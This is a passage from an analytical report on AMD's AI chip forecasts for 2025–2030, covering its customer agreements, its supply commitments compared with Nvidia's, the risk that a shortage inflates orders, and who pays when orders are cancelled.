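PC chips are more likely to cause trouble. AMD's revenue from PCs and gaming fell 8% in the third quarter, to $3.7 billion. Some of the added inventory could be processors for PCs that manufacturers no longer want to build because memory has become expensive. AMD can't use those chips in a Helios rack, so strong AI demand would not help it sell them.

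## The AI demand AMD is planning for

Between November 2025 and November 2026, AMD raised most of its forecasts, some more than once. Its main reason was the spread of AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and need far more computing than a chatbot answering a question. Some of the forecasts are for AMD's own revenue, and others are for whole markets in which it competes with Nvidia, Intel and chips that its customers design for themselves.

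### The targets of November 2025

At a meeting with financial analysts on 11 November 2025, AMD (2025) set the target that Su repeated in March 2026, for revenue to grow by more than 35% a year over three to five years. Over the same period, it aimed to increase data center revenue by more than 60% a year. Within data centers, it aimed for AI revenue, mainly from Instinct accelerators, to grow by more than 80% a year. It aimed for growth of more than 10% in its other businesses, such as PC and gaming chips.

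The table shows how many times its starting size each business would reach at exactly the target rate.

| Business | Growth per year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of AMD | 35% | 2.5 times | 4.5 times |
| Data center | 60% | 4.1 times | 10.5 times |
| Data center AI | 80% | 5.8 times | 18.9 times |

AMD's data center revenue was $16.6 billion in 2025, so growth of 60% a year would bring it to $68 billion in 2028 and $174 billion in 2030. The 2030 figure is 10.5 times the 2025 figure, but if revenue per wafer rose by half, AMD would need seven times as many wafers. Suppliers could not meet that demand by slightly increasing output at their existing plants.

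The targets are consistent over three years but not over five. At 35% annual growth, AMD's total revenue would reach $155 billion in 2030, but at 60%, data center revenue alone would reach $174 billion. Adding the other businesses at 10% brings the total to $203 billion. AMD wrote "greater than" before every rate, so the targets don't strictly contradict each other, but the data center target seems to fit the first few years better than the last. The difference between $155 billion and $203 billion is large for a supplier deciding what to build for 2030.

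### Server processors

AMD has revised its estimates most for server CPUs. In *Advancing AI 2026* (2026), a transcript of AMD's July event in San Francisco, Su puts the current market at $25 billion and goes through the company's earlier estimates. 东方财富网 reports the latest estimate, from the November results call.

| When AMD made the estimate | Growth per year | Market in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% to 20% | About $60 billion |
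| May 2026 | More than 35% for five years | About $112 billion (calculated from $25 billion) |
| July 2026 | More than 50% | More than $200 billion |
| November 2026 | Not given | About $220 billion |

An AI agent needs accelerators to run its model and CPUs for most of the work between the model's answers, such as searching a database, running a program or passing a result to another agent. Su said AMD's largest cloud customers had told the company they would need more CPUs as they ran more AI. She also said that running models would take about 60% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2026, the first year it would take more than training.

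She supported this with a chart of tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process. The world was using more than 35 quadrillion a month, nearly 160 times the number two years earlier. Chip sales have grown far more slowly, partly because newer chips and models process each token more cheaply. The number of tokens is therefore a poor guide to how many processors the world will need in 2030.

### Accelerators

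Su's best-known forecast is that the accelerator market will reach about $1.4 trillion by 2030. In July, she said her prediction a year earlier of $500 billion by 2028 had felt like a very big number at the time but now looked conservative.

The new figure is nearly three times the old one, but it is for a date two years later. When Su gave the $500 billion estimate, she expected the market to grow by more than 60% a year. Two more years of 60% growth would have brought the market to $1.28 trillion, so the July figure is only about 9% above the old trend.

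It is much further above what AMD told investors in November 2025. The company then expected the whole market for data center chips, including CPUs and networking, to reach $1 trillion in 2030. Subtracting $60 billion for server CPUs leaves at most $940 billion for accelerators, so accelerator growth would have had to slow to 37% a year or less after 2028. By July 2026, AMD apparently no longer expected that slowdown. The change matters a great deal for a plan that runs three to five years ahead because it affects 2029 and 2030 most.

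AMD could meet its own target with a fairly small share of such a market. It doesn't publish its yearly accelerator revenue, but if that was about $7 billion in 2025, growth of 80% a year would bring it to $132 billion in 2030, or 9% of $1.4 trillion. If the market were half that size, AMD would need a 19% share and would have to take much more business from Nvidia.

### The forecast for 2027

On its August results call, AMD forecast that server CPU revenue would grow by more than 70% in 2027 and that data center revenue would more than double. An analyst estimated that Instinct would bring in $30 billion that year, which Su called "probably too low", according to DIGITIMES's *AMD says US$30 billion estimate for 2027 Instinct revenue may be too low*.

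On 3 November Su raised the CPU forecast to a doubling and said that total revenue would grow by more than 80% in 2027. EconoTimes' *AMD expects revenue growth above 80% in 2027 on AI chip demand* (2026) reports that she expected data center AI to more than double but would not give an exact rate. Ehsan (2026), in *AMD Just Doubled Its Own Long-Term Growth Target for 2027*, calculates that 80% growth would bring 2027 revenue to about $93.9 billion, up from about $52.2 billion in 2026, based on AMD's reported revenue and its fourth-quarter forecast.

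That is more than the $85 billion that the 35% target implies for 2028, so AMD would be over a year ahead of schedule. It could then slow to 18% a year from 2028 to 2030 and still average 35% over the five years. As Ehsan points out, Su compared a forecast for one year with a target for several, and AMD has not replaced the older target. So AMD has not said publicly how fast it now expects revenue to grow in 2029 and 2030, the years for which it most needs suppliers to build capacity.

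The 2027 forecast also depends on supply. Su said that demand exceeded supply, that customers had expanded their plans, and that AMD had "secured more supply to support that growth". If AMD can sell all the chips it can make, its revenue forecast mostly reflects how much its suppliers will deliver. Part of the increase since August may therefore come from AMD securing more wafers, packaging and memory.

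AMD is already spending money on this growth. Its inventory reached $11.5 billion in September, according to Ehsan, up 35% from June.

### What the large customers have agreed to

Four customers have announced large deployments of AMD's accelerators. They mostly give the size in gigawatts of electrical power that the finished systems will draw. One gigawatt is enough for roughly 250,000 to 333,000 accelerators.

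| Customer | Announced | Volume | Start | What AMD gives or invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 gigawatts over several product generations | First gigawatt from the second half of 2026 | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Oracle | October 2025 | 50,000 accelerators at first, about 0.15 to 0.2 gigawatts | Third quarter of 2026 | Nothing announced |
| Meta | February 2026 | Up to 6 gigawatts | First gigawatt from the second half of 2026 | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares, and $1 billion invested in Meta |
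| Anthropic | July 2026 | Up to 2 gigawatts | First gigawatt from the first half of 2027 | Investment of up to $5 billion in Anthropic |

None of the announcements gives a minimum that the customer must buy. The contracts may contain one, but AMD had only $222 million of longer-term revenue under contract in June 2026, so any long-term minimums must have been small then. The customers probably order one stage at a time.

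AMD and OpenAI's joint announcement, reprinted by Wccftech, describes a "6 gigawatt agreement" that starts with the MI450 generation. OpenAI has a warrant to buy AMD shares for one cent each. It gains the right to buy the first batch when the first gigawatt is deployed, and further batches as its purchases approach six gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, the last of them $600, and OpenAI has to meet technical and commercial milestones.

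Meta has a very similar agreement. *AMD Partners with Meta on 6GW GPU Deployment, Issues 160M-Share Warrants* describes a first gigawatt built around a custom version of the MI450 and AMD's Venice CPUs. A chip customized for Meta is harder to sell to anyone else, so ordering parts early is riskier for AMD. By late October, Meta had installed its first Helios racks and was testing them, according to Dina (2026) in *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*. AMD expected a wider deployment "in the near future".

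Unlike a take-or-pay contract, the warrants reward customers for buying rather than penalizing them for stopping. A customer that stops buying gives up its remaining shares. If the 160 million shares were spread evenly over six gigawatts, each gigawatt would earn the customer 26.7 million shares, worth $12.9 billion at AMD's closing price of $483.90 on 3 November. AMD has not said that the batches are equal, and some could not vest at that price. But the shares for a gigawatt could be worth about as much as the accelerators in it. Customers plan to install roughly 3 gigawatts in 2027, so $30 billion of Instinct revenue that year would be $10 billion per gigawatt.

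The warrants give OpenAI and Meta a strong reason to keep buying as long as AMD's share price is high. If AI demand weakened, the share price would probably fall too, and the warrants would be worth less just when AMD most needed its customers to keep buying.

Oracle rents computing capacity to other companies. Its first 50,000 accelerators would fill about 700 Helios racks, and it plans to add more in 2027 and later. Some of Oracle's capacity may serve OpenAI, one of its largest customers, so the volumes in the table might overlap.

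Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the last of the four to sign. AMD (2026) announced that Anthropic would deploy "up to" 2 gigawatts and that AMD "has committed" to invest up to $5 billion. The wording is firmer about AMD's investment than about Anthropic's purchases. ICAI's *Anthropic as AI Infrastructure Race Accelerates* reports that AMD will release the money in stages. AMD disclosed commitments of up to $5 billion after the end of June without naming a recipient. These are probably the Anthropic investment, in which case they don't secure any supply for AMD.

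At the July event, Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, described the company's test of AMD's earlier MI355 accelerator. One engineer asked Claude to get a rack working and left it running over a weekend, and the performance of Anthropic's leading model kept improving during that time. Su presented this as good news, and it is, because customers have long hesitated to leave Nvidia's software. But if AI makes it this easy to move a model onto AMD's chips, it will also make it easier to move to another company's, so customers in 2030 may be less tied to AMD than chip buyers were to their suppliers in the past.

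### Do the agreements cover the forecast?

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic could together take up to 14 gigawatts. If deployments started at the 3 gigawatts planned for 2027 and grew by 60% a year, in line with AMD's data center target, they would develop as follows.

| Year | Gigawatts deployed | HBM stacks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3.0 | 9 to 12 million |
| 2028 | 4.8 | 14 to 19 million |
| 2029 | 7.7 | 23 to 31 million |
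| 2030 | 12.3 | 37 to 49 million |
| Total | 27.8 | 83 to 111 million |

The memory estimates assume that every accelerator is like the MI455X, with 12 stacks and a power draw of 3 to 4 kilowatts. Later models will differ, so the last two rows are very rough.

Even if the three customers took everything they could, their 14 gigawatts would cover only half of the total. To keep growing at 60% a year, AMD would need either larger orders than these customers have announced or several new customers of the same size. Microsoft, already among the first users of Helios, is one candidate. AMD's agreements make strong sales in 2027 and 2028 more likely, but they don't cover most of the volume for 2030.

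### How far ahead AMD can see

In the summer of 2026, Su said that AMD had 12 to 18 months of visibility into its customers' data centers, which from August 2026 means until sometime between August 2027 and February 2028. She is planning three to five years ahead, to between late 2029 and late 2031. AMD therefore has to plan at least a year and a half of that period, and possibly four years, without knowing where its accelerators will go.

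AMD's visibility into this demand is fairly detailed. In November an analyst asked whether customers would have the money and land for the 3 gigawatts planned for 2027. Su answered that AMD had planned the increase with them and could see their land, power and buildings for that year. According to Kovar, she said AMD knows "where the GPUs are going", down to the individual data center.

It makes sense that this knowledge extends only a year or two ahead. A company may secure land and a grid connection many years before a data center opens, but it can choose the accelerators much later. A new generation comes out about once a year, so choosing early could leave the company with an older product.

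With 12 to 18 months of visibility, AMD would learn between the end of June and the end of December 2028 which building the accelerator that ships on 31 December 2029 was for. A packager might still have time to order equipment for an existing hall, and wafer production would not have to start until 2029. But TSMC would have needed to commit to a new fab more than a year earlier, and a memory maker more than two years earlier. AMD therefore has to ask for that capacity before any customer can tell it where the accelerator will be installed.

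AMD has some information about the years in between. It is working with several AI companies to adapt the MI500, the next generation of Instinct, to their planned multi-gigawatt deployments, according to 东方财富网. AMD can learn from these talks how much memory customers want per accelerator and roughly how many racks they hope to install. The six-gigawatt agreements also give it a rough idea of what OpenAI and Meta may want. Beyond that, AMD has to rely on its estimates of the whole market and the share it can win.

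A plan for 2030 can be useful even if it doesn't specify which data centers the chips will go to, because TSMC only needs to know whether AMD will want the wafers. AMD can be more confident about its total sales than about sales to any one customer, because if one customer delays, another may take its accelerators. This helps much less if a few companies buy most of the accelerators and all cut back together.

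### How good AMD's forecasts have been

Su said in July that companies were adopting AI agents "much, much faster than any of us thought". Between 2025 and 2026, AMD more than tripled its estimate of the server CPU market in 2030. If AMD had arranged its 2030 CPU supply in 2025 and aimed for a fixed share of the market, it would have asked for less than a third of what it now thinks it needs, so planning five years ahead would not have prevented the CPU shortage.

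AMD has also underestimated demand for accelerators. In October 2023, it expected to sell $2 billion of them in 2024, but it sold more than $5 billion. Its forecasts for the 2027 accelerator market changed even faster. Su put that market at $150 billion in June 2023 and at $400 billion six months later.

AMD's revenue forecasts have recently been close when made one quarter ahead. With its August results, AMD (2026) forecast third-quarter revenue of about $13 billion. Actual revenue was $13.4 billion, above the top of its forecast range, according to *AMD earnings* (Dina, 2026). Server CPU sales beat AMD's forecast by more. AMD had expected them to grow by more than 80% in the quarter, and they more than doubled.

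But AMD can also be far too optimistic. In August 2022, with less than two months of the quarter left, it forecast quarterly revenue of $6.7 billion. The PC market then collapsed, and PC makers that had built up large stocks of processors suddenly stopped ordering. Revenue came to about $5.6 billion, 16% less than forecast. If a forecast made that late in a quarter can be off by 16%, one for 2030 could easily be wrong by half or more.

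AMD's forecasts since 2023 have repeatedly proved too low, but all of them were made during a single boom. They show that AMD was slow to recognize how fast AI spending would grow, and give little evidence about whether it would notice a slowdown in time. After raising its estimates so often, AMD may also overcorrect. Su said AMD revises its market forecasts every few months based on what customers tell it, which works well when customers know their own needs.

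### Power and capital

AMD benefits if suppliers and investors believe in a large market, so an outside estimate is a useful check. In April 2025 the consultancy McKinsey published three scenarios for AI data centers in *The cost of compute*. McKinsey advises many companies that build or equip data centers, but it doesn't sell chips. The last column of the table is calculated by assuming that yearly additions grow 30% a year for five years.

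| Scenario | AI capacity added, 2025 to 2030 | Investment | Added in 2030 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 78 gigawatts | $3.7 trillion | About 25 gigawatts |
| Middle | 125 gigawatts | $5.2 trillion | About 39 gigawatts |
| Accelerated | 205 gigawatts | $7.9 trillion | About 65 gigawatts |

Comparing AMD's $1.4 trillion forecast for 2030 with McKinsey's scenarios requires converting it into gigawatts. If each gigawatt takes $30 billion of accelerators, the forecast implies 47 gigawatts in that year, which is between McKinsey's middle and accelerated scenarios and roughly a tenth of average US electricity demand. At $15 billion per gigawatt, it implies 93 gigawatts, well above all three scenarios. Some of the new accelerators would replace old ones in existing buildings, which would reduce the need for new power.

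McKinsey published its scenarios before agents became common, so its figures may be too low, as AMD's own were at the time. AMD's current forecast isn't absurd compared with those scenarios, but it requires data centers to grow faster than McKinsey thought most likely.

McKinsey warned that weak electricity grids could hold back construction, and that companies could be left with assets they couldn't use if they built too much. Power is a hard limit for AMD because customers can't run Helios racks without a grid connection, however many AMD can supply. More efficient chips would help only partly, since customers would probably use the power they saved to run more AI.

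Capital may become a limit sooner. McKinsey's middle scenario works out to about $42 billion per gigawatt, including buildings, power equipment and chips. At that price, the 3 gigawatts planned for 2027 would cost AMD's customers about $125 billion, and the 14 gigawatts in the agreements almost $590 billion. They would have to find this money while paying for Nvidia's systems and the chips they design themselves.

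Even Meta, one of the most profitable companies in the world, has begun selling shares to pay for AI. In October 2026 it launched a $35 billion offering as part of a plan to raise up to $95 billion, Dina reports. The full $95 billion would pay for a little over 2 gigawatts at McKinsey's average cost. Investors asked for about five times as many ordinary shares as Meta was selling, so money was still easy to raise. OpenAI and Anthropic have no advertising business like Meta's, so their purchases from AMD depend much more on investors continuing to fund them.

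## Lasting demand or a race for scarce capacity

AMD could plan supply for 2030 without being sure that customers will still want so many accelerators by then. It may be planning further ahead because it expects demand to last, but suppliers' lead times may also leave it no choice, rivals may be reserving capacity first, or Su may have wanted to influence suppliers, customers and investors. All four explanations could be partly true, but each leads to a different prediction.

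| Explanation | What else should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| AMD expects demand to last | AMD spends money on the later years, and customers commit to those years too |
| Lead times leave no choice | Other buyers of the same parts plan about as far ahead, even if their own markets are weak |
| Rivals are reserving capacity | Reservations grow faster than sales, especially for the scarcest parts |
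| The statement is meant to persuade | Su makes it where suppliers and investors will hear it, and little binding action follows |

### Signs that AMD expects demand to last

AMD has raised its market forecasts several times and committed some money based on them. It has signed data center leases of up to 16 years, which it would be unlikely to do if it expected the AI boom to end in 2028. It has been more cautious about buying parts. At the end of June, only $4.6 billion of its binding commitments fell in 2029 or later.

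Other companies' contracts and forecasts are also better evidence of demand over the next two years than of demand in 2030. According to Wallstreetcn, Nvidia has disclosed that Anthropic signed up for 2.6 gigawatts of computing capacity from several cloud companies, worth more than $180 billion, with deliveries running to 2028. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia also raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, from 70% to about 75%.

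A shortage can also make demand look more lasting than it is. A cloud company that fears it won't get accelerators in 2029 may order them for 2028 instead. Chip designers would then see orders grow rapidly in 2028 and fall afterward.

### Why lead times are not the whole explanation

Fabs already took years to build before the AI boom, so lead times alone can't explain why AMD would plan further ahead now. When a foundry has spare capacity, its customers can order a few months before they need the chips, because the foundry has already done the long-term planning and taken the risk. In a shortage, a customer that waits may get nothing. Lead times probably determine how far ahead AMD has to plan, and the shortage explains why it can no longer leave that planning to its suppliers.

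Nvidia seems to plan about as far ahead as AMD. Kerravala reports that Nvidia's supply agreements extend through the end of the decade. But Nvidia is selling into the same boom as AMD, so its long agreements could equally reflect confidence in AI demand.

Phone and car companies are a better test because they sell few AI accelerators, if any. Samsung's long-term memory contracts have attracted customers from both industries. These customers have good reason to sign even if they expect little growth of their own, because AI companies are buying so much of the available memory. This suggests that scarcity alone would be enough to make AMD plan further ahead, even if it were less optimistic about 2030.

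### What Nvidia has reserved

Nvidia reports its obligations to buy components and manufacturing capacity as supply commitments. In August 2026, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said these had risen from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, "primarily for memory procurement", according to Jon Peddie Research. By November they had reached $390 billion, according to Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. The table's two earlier figures come from Nvidia's quarterly reports, and its first percentage comes from Alpha Spread.

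| End of quarter | Nvidia's supply commitments | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | +63% |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | +89% |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | +25% |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | +134% |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | +40% |

Nvidia's commitments grew almost eightfold in a year, while its quarterly revenue doubled to $115.8 billion. Based on its gross margin, the products it sold in the October 2026 quarter cost it about $29 billion. At that rate, the commitments would cover more than 13 quarters of sales, up from about three a year earlier. AMD's commitments in June covered about six quarters, even counting its cloud and license contracts.

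However, Nvidia expects sales to grow. If its costs grew by 75% a year, it would spend the $390 billion in a little over seven quarters, by about August 2028. Memory has also become more expensive, so part of the increase reflects higher prices rather than larger volumes. Even allowing for growth and higher prices, Nvidia is locking in supply much further ahead than it did in 2025.

Some of this capacity is at companies that AMD also relies on. The substrate makers Kinsus and Unimicron and the packager SPIL, three of AMD's partners in Taiwan, have all made expansion agreements with Nvidia. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*, a reprint of Nvidia's November press release, gives these details:

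| Supplier | What Nvidia has arranged | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kinsus | More than 3.5 times the current substrate capacity dedicated to Nvidia | Third quarter of 2028 |
| SPIL | More packaging capacity dedicated to Nvidia, with multibillion-dollar funding | Mid-2029 |
| Amkor | Packaging expansion in Arizona and South Korea, in agreements of nearly $3 billion that include prepayments | No completion date given |

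*Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) described the October deals as reserving capacity at nearly every stage through 2028. Most of that capacity is on new production lines, so Nvidia is not taking existing ones away from AMD. But Kinsus and SPIL have a limited number of engineers, sites and machines, and they will use some of them for Nvidia.

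The timing partly supports the idea that AMD is reacting to rivals. Nvidia disclosed the jump to $279 billion on 26 August, six weeks before Su's tour. AMD had announced its Taiwan investment three months earlier, but by then Nvidia's commitments had more than doubled since October 2025.

It is harder to show that Nvidia has reserved more than it needs. Hardware Compass' *Többéves memóriaszerződéseket kötött az NVIDIA* (2026) cites a report by Edgewater Research that Nvidia may have signed multi-year deals with SK hynix and Micron while slightly lowering its memory forecasts for its Rubin chips. *Nvidia and SK hynix ink multi-year memory co-development and supply agreement* (Shilov, 2026) confirms the SK hynix deal. If Nvidia also lowered its forecasts, it was buying security of supply as well as memory. But the claim about the forecasts is second-hand, and CIO Dive reports a simpler reason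 for long contracts, which is that Nvidia expects memory supply to remain a constraint through the end of fiscal 2028.

### Broadcom and the cloud companies

Broadcom designs custom AI chips with large cloud and AI companies. On its results call in March 2026, its chief executive, Hock Tan, said Broadcom expected more than $100 billion in AI chip revenue in 2027 and had secured the supply for it. He also said the company had secured advanced wafers, HBM and substrates through 2028.

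Some of its customers have arranged supply for longer. Broadcom disclosed in an April 2026 filing that it had a long-term agreement to develop and supply Google's TPUs, the accelerators Google designs for its own data centers. In a separate agreement, Broadcom assured Google a supply of networking and other components for its AI racks, possibly until 2031. Later that month, Meta extended its partnership with Broadcom on custom accelerators through 2029, starting with more than a gigawatt.

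Amazon reveals less about the wafers and memory it has reserved for its Trainium accelerators, but its chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to shareholders in April that customers had already reserved much of Trainium4, which was about 18 months from general release.

Custom chips compete with AMD's accelerators for advanced wafers, packaging and HBM. Meta, one of AMD's largest customers, has its own custom chips and so competes with AMD for these supplies. If TSMC gives more wafers to Meta's chips, AMD may have fewer for the accelerators that Meta has agreed to buy.

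### How a shortage inflates orders

Buyers who compete for scarce parts may order more than they need. Suppose a supplier can make 100 units, and two buyers, A and B, each need 80. The supplier divides its output in proportion to their orders, and both buyers can cancel for free.

| Situation | A orders | B orders | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both order what they need | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
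| A doubles its order | 160 | 80 | 67 | 33 |
| B doubles its order too | 160 | 160 | 50 | 50 |

A gains 17 units by doubling its order. B then has to double its order to get back to 50. Neither is better off than if both had ordered only what they needed, but the supplier now has orders for 320 units when the buyers need only 160. If it believes the orders and expands to 320, the buyers will take 160 and cancel the rest, leaving half the plant idle.

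The buyers have no reason to stop at doubling their orders. To receive all 80 units, one buyer would have to order four times as much as the other, and the other could respond in the same way.

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) analyzes how buyers inflate their orders when supply is rationed. In the model, buyers don't know how much the supplier can deliver. A buyer that inflates its order risks receiving everything it asked for, but buyers still order more than they would without rationing.

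Rationing is one of four causes they give for the bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than final sales and the distortion grows at each step up the supply chain. Another is how buyers update their forecasts. Suppose a company sells 100 units a month and keeps two months' sales in stock. If sales rise to 110 and it expects them to stay there, it needs 110 units to sell and 20 more to bring its stock up to 220. It orders 130, so a 10% rise in sales causes a 30% rise in orders. The remaining causes are ordering in large batches and buying early when prices are expected to rise, which is an obvious temptation in the memory market of 2026.

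A companion article, *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), describes a precedent in the memory industry. During the DRAM shortages of the 1980s, computer makers ordered the same chips from several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and canceled the other orders.

One proposal is for suppliers to divide scarce goods according to past sales instead of current orders. This would remove the reward for exaggerating orders, but it would hurt AMD, which is trying to grow quickly from a much smaller base than Nvidia. TSMC has not published the rule it uses. If past purchases count for much, AMD has a particular reason to discuss its needs for later years before TSMC decides how much capacity to build.

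### When several chip designers plan for one data center

Suppliers can overestimate demand even when every chip designer is honest. A cloud company planning a one-gigawatt data center might negotiate with AMD, Nvidia and Broadcom. If each expected to win and asked TSMC for enough wafers to fill the building, TSMC would receive requests for three gigawatts of chips, although the customer would install only one. If each designer instead put its chance of winning at one third and requested wafers for a third of a gigawatt, the requests would add up to one gigawatt.

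Anthropic's agreements illustrate how hard this is to detect from outside. It has announced up to 2 gigawatts with AMD and up to 5 gigawatts with Amazon, and it plans to use about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPUs through Broadcom, starting in 2027. Adding the 2.6 gigawatts that Nvidia disclosed, presumably for Nvidia systems, brings the total to about 13 gigawatts. Anthropic may want all of it, but some of the agreements set only upper limits, and according to Broadcom's filing, Anthropic's use of the TPU capacity depends on its continued commercial success. If Anthropic eventually needs only 8 gigawatts, some of its suppliers will have planned for too much.

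TSMC makes chips for all the designers in these examples, so it can add up their requests and compare the total with what the market could plausibly use. A substrate maker that supplied only one of them could not make that comparison.

TSMC also asks the companies that will use the chips about demand. On its January 2026 results call, Wei said he was "very nervous" about investing more than $50 billion in a year. He had spent three or four months talking to TSMC's customers and their customers, including the large cloud providers. They showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he checked that they could afford their plans. When he asked whether they would have enough electricity, they said that they had started arranging power years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck.

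These conversations help catch double counting, because a cloud company knows whether AMD and Nvidia are both planning for the same building. They are less useful for predicting whether the company will still want the chips in 2030. Cloud companies also have little reason to discourage TSMC from building too much, since they would get more chips at lower prices. Wei still distrusted the customers' combined numbers in July, so he was evidently reducing them, but he did not say by how much.

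Checking that customers can pay is also less useful when chip companies help to finance them. According to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*, Nvidia has committed credit support for AI data centers, including up to $105 billion tied to an OpenAI campus in Ohio. AMD guarantees some partners' leases and is investing in Anthropic. A customer may therefore look able to pay partly because its chip suppliers are backing it financially.

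### Whether binding terms keep orders honest

One reply to these concerns is that a company should have less reason to inflate its orders when it has to pay for everything it orders. The 1980s computer makers could cancel their duplicate orders, whereas Micron's new contracts, for example, combine take-or-pay terms with large deposits.

But the strength of this deterrent depends on how likely the buyer thinks a shortage is. In the earlier example, suppose A has to pay for everything the supplier delivers. If the shortage continues, A still gets 17 more units by doubling its order from 80 to 160. If the supplier turns out to have plenty of capacity, A receives all 160 and must pay for 80 that it can't use. The next table uses the two companies' gross margins in their latest quarters and assumes that each unit sells for $100 and that unused units are worthless.

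| A's gross margin | Gain from doubling in a shortage | Loss if supply is plentiful | Doubling pays if the chance of a shortage is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% (AMD's) | $933 | $3,520 | 79% |
| 75% (Nvidia's) | $1,250 | $2,000 | 62% |

Memory makers and chip designers agree that supply will be tight in 2027, so a buyer could reasonably put the chance of a shortage that year above either threshold. Take-or-pay terms would then do little to stop the buyer from exaggerating its demand. The same terms would be a much stronger deterrent for 2030, when many new fabs should be open. They also deter Nvidia less than AMD, because a missed sale costs Nvidia more and an unused part costs it less. Nvidia may also benefit if the parts it reserves would otherwise have gone to a competitor.

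Real contracts may deter less than the example suggests, because buyers can resell ordinary memory and suppliers may agree to renegotiate with a large customer.

A binding order shows only that the buyer believes its own forecast. Nvidia's $390 billion in commitments is good evidence that it expects to sell many accelerators, but its customers could still change their plans. Wallstreetcn notes that large memory commitments can reflect either confidence in future orders or a hedge against shortage, and that the difference matters if demand weakens.

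The reply is weakest for the years Su was talking about. In June, AMD had few binding commitments for 2029 and later, so being wrong about most of what it tells suppliers about those years would still cost it little money.

### What AMD gains by saying it

Su's remarks in October had several audiences, most obviously the suppliers she was visiting. If they expand production, AMD will have a better chance of getting the parts it needs, even if it doesn't buy all the added output. Large customers also want to know that AMD can deliver for several years, especially since Nvidia promotes its own supply chain as "a strategic advantage".

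Investors were listening too. AsiaOne noted that AMD's market value had recently passed $1 trillion. A price that high depends heavily on profits several years away. A month later, after the shares fell sharply, Su again drew attention to the next three to five years.

AMD followed Su's remarks with obligations of its own, which it would have had little reason to do if the remarks were meant only to persuade. In November it told analysts that it had long-term agreements with memory suppliers. The agreements could have been under way before October, but that would also mean Su was describing something AMD was already doing.

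AMD has also become more specific about wafers. On 4 December, Su attended the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth fab in Arizona, and AMD (2026) announced that it planned to make future high-performance products in the state on A14, the process that follows 2-nanometer. TSMC doesn't expect volume production of A14 anywhere until 2028, so AMD is choosing the process and location for these products more than a year before volume production.

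The announcement is still a plan with no stated volumes or dollar amounts, and AMD had political reasons to make it at a ceremony President Trump attended. The memory agreements are better evidence that AMD's long-term planning is more than a message to suppliers, because AMD can lose money on a supply contract if its forecast is wrong.

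## What happens if demand falls short

If demand fell short, AMD's losses would depend on how early its customers warned it and what its contracts let it cancel. Suppose a cloud company can't get a grid connection and drops an order for 100,000 accelerators. With a year's notice, production has not begun, and AMD can withdraw every order that isn't yet firm. With seven months' notice, the memory maker has started the HBM wafers, but TSMC has not started the processors. With four months' notice, both are in production, and AMD can stop only the packaging. With one month's notice, AMD can stop almost nothing.

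### Who pays for a canceled order

Suppose each accelerator sells for $30,000 and costs AMD $13,200, which matches its overall gross margin of 56%. The order is then worth $3 billion, and the parts cost $1.32 billion. The table shows four possible outcomes of a late cancellation, before counting any resale proceeds.

| What the customer owes AMD | What AMD owes its suppliers | Result for AMD | Who bears most of the cost |
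|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Misses $1.68 billion of expected margin | Suppliers, with unsold parts and idle capacity |
| Nothing | The full price of the parts | Pays $1.32 billion for parts it can't use | AMD |
| A 20% deposit, which it forfeits | The full price of the parts | Loses $720 million | AMD and the customer |
| The full price of the order | The full price of the parts | Earns its normal margin | The customer, with accelerators it can't install |

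If demand falls short, AMD is probably most at risk of having to pay for unneeded parts on orders due within a year. In June 2026, it had large binding commitments for the following six months and very little long-term revenue under contract. It had committed to so little for 2029 and later that suppliers would bear most of the loss on anything they built for it.

A customer may postpone its order rather than cancel it. Holding $1.32 billion of parts for a year at 5% interest would cost AMD $66 million, which it could easily afford. But a newer generation of accelerators would probably be on sale by then. If AMD had to cut the price of the delayed accelerators by a quarter, it would lose $750 million in revenue.

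If AMD's sales fell, its orders to suppliers would fall by a larger percentage, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. Suppose AMD sells 100 units a quarter and keeps 140 in stock, roughly the ratio in its recent accounts. If sales fall to 80, it needs only 112 in stock, so it can use 28 units of its stock and order only 52 the next quarter. A 20% fall in sales would then cause a 48% fall in orders, as long as AMD's contracts let it order so little.

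### What other buyers could use

| What is left over | Who else could use it | What happens when a new generation arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry capacity, before production starts | Any company with a chip designed for the same process | It keeps most of its value, because older processes sell for years |
| Processor wafers in production | Only AMD | They lose value quickly |
| Memory fab capacity | Buyers of ordinary memory | It keeps most of its value |
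| Finished HBM4 stacks | Accelerator makers that have qualified them | Their value falls as buyers move to HBM4E |
| Interposers and substrates | Only AMD, because they fit its own chips | They become scrap if AMD ends the product |
| Finished accelerators and racks | Other AI and cloud companies | They have to compete with more efficient models |

AMD could use some of the spare foundry capacity itself. The MI455X and the Venice server CPU both use TSMC's 2-nanometer process, so if accelerator sales fell while CPUs were still scarce, AMD could ask TSMC to make more CPUs.

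Memory would be harder to reuse once it was stacked. Some stacks that suit AMD may be too slow for other customers.

Finished accelerators lose value partly because electricity is scarce. If a new model does twice as much work per kilowatt, a company that fills its data center with older chips gets half the computing from the same grid connection. It might refuse the older chips even at a steep discount.

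### AMD's agreement with GlobalFoundries

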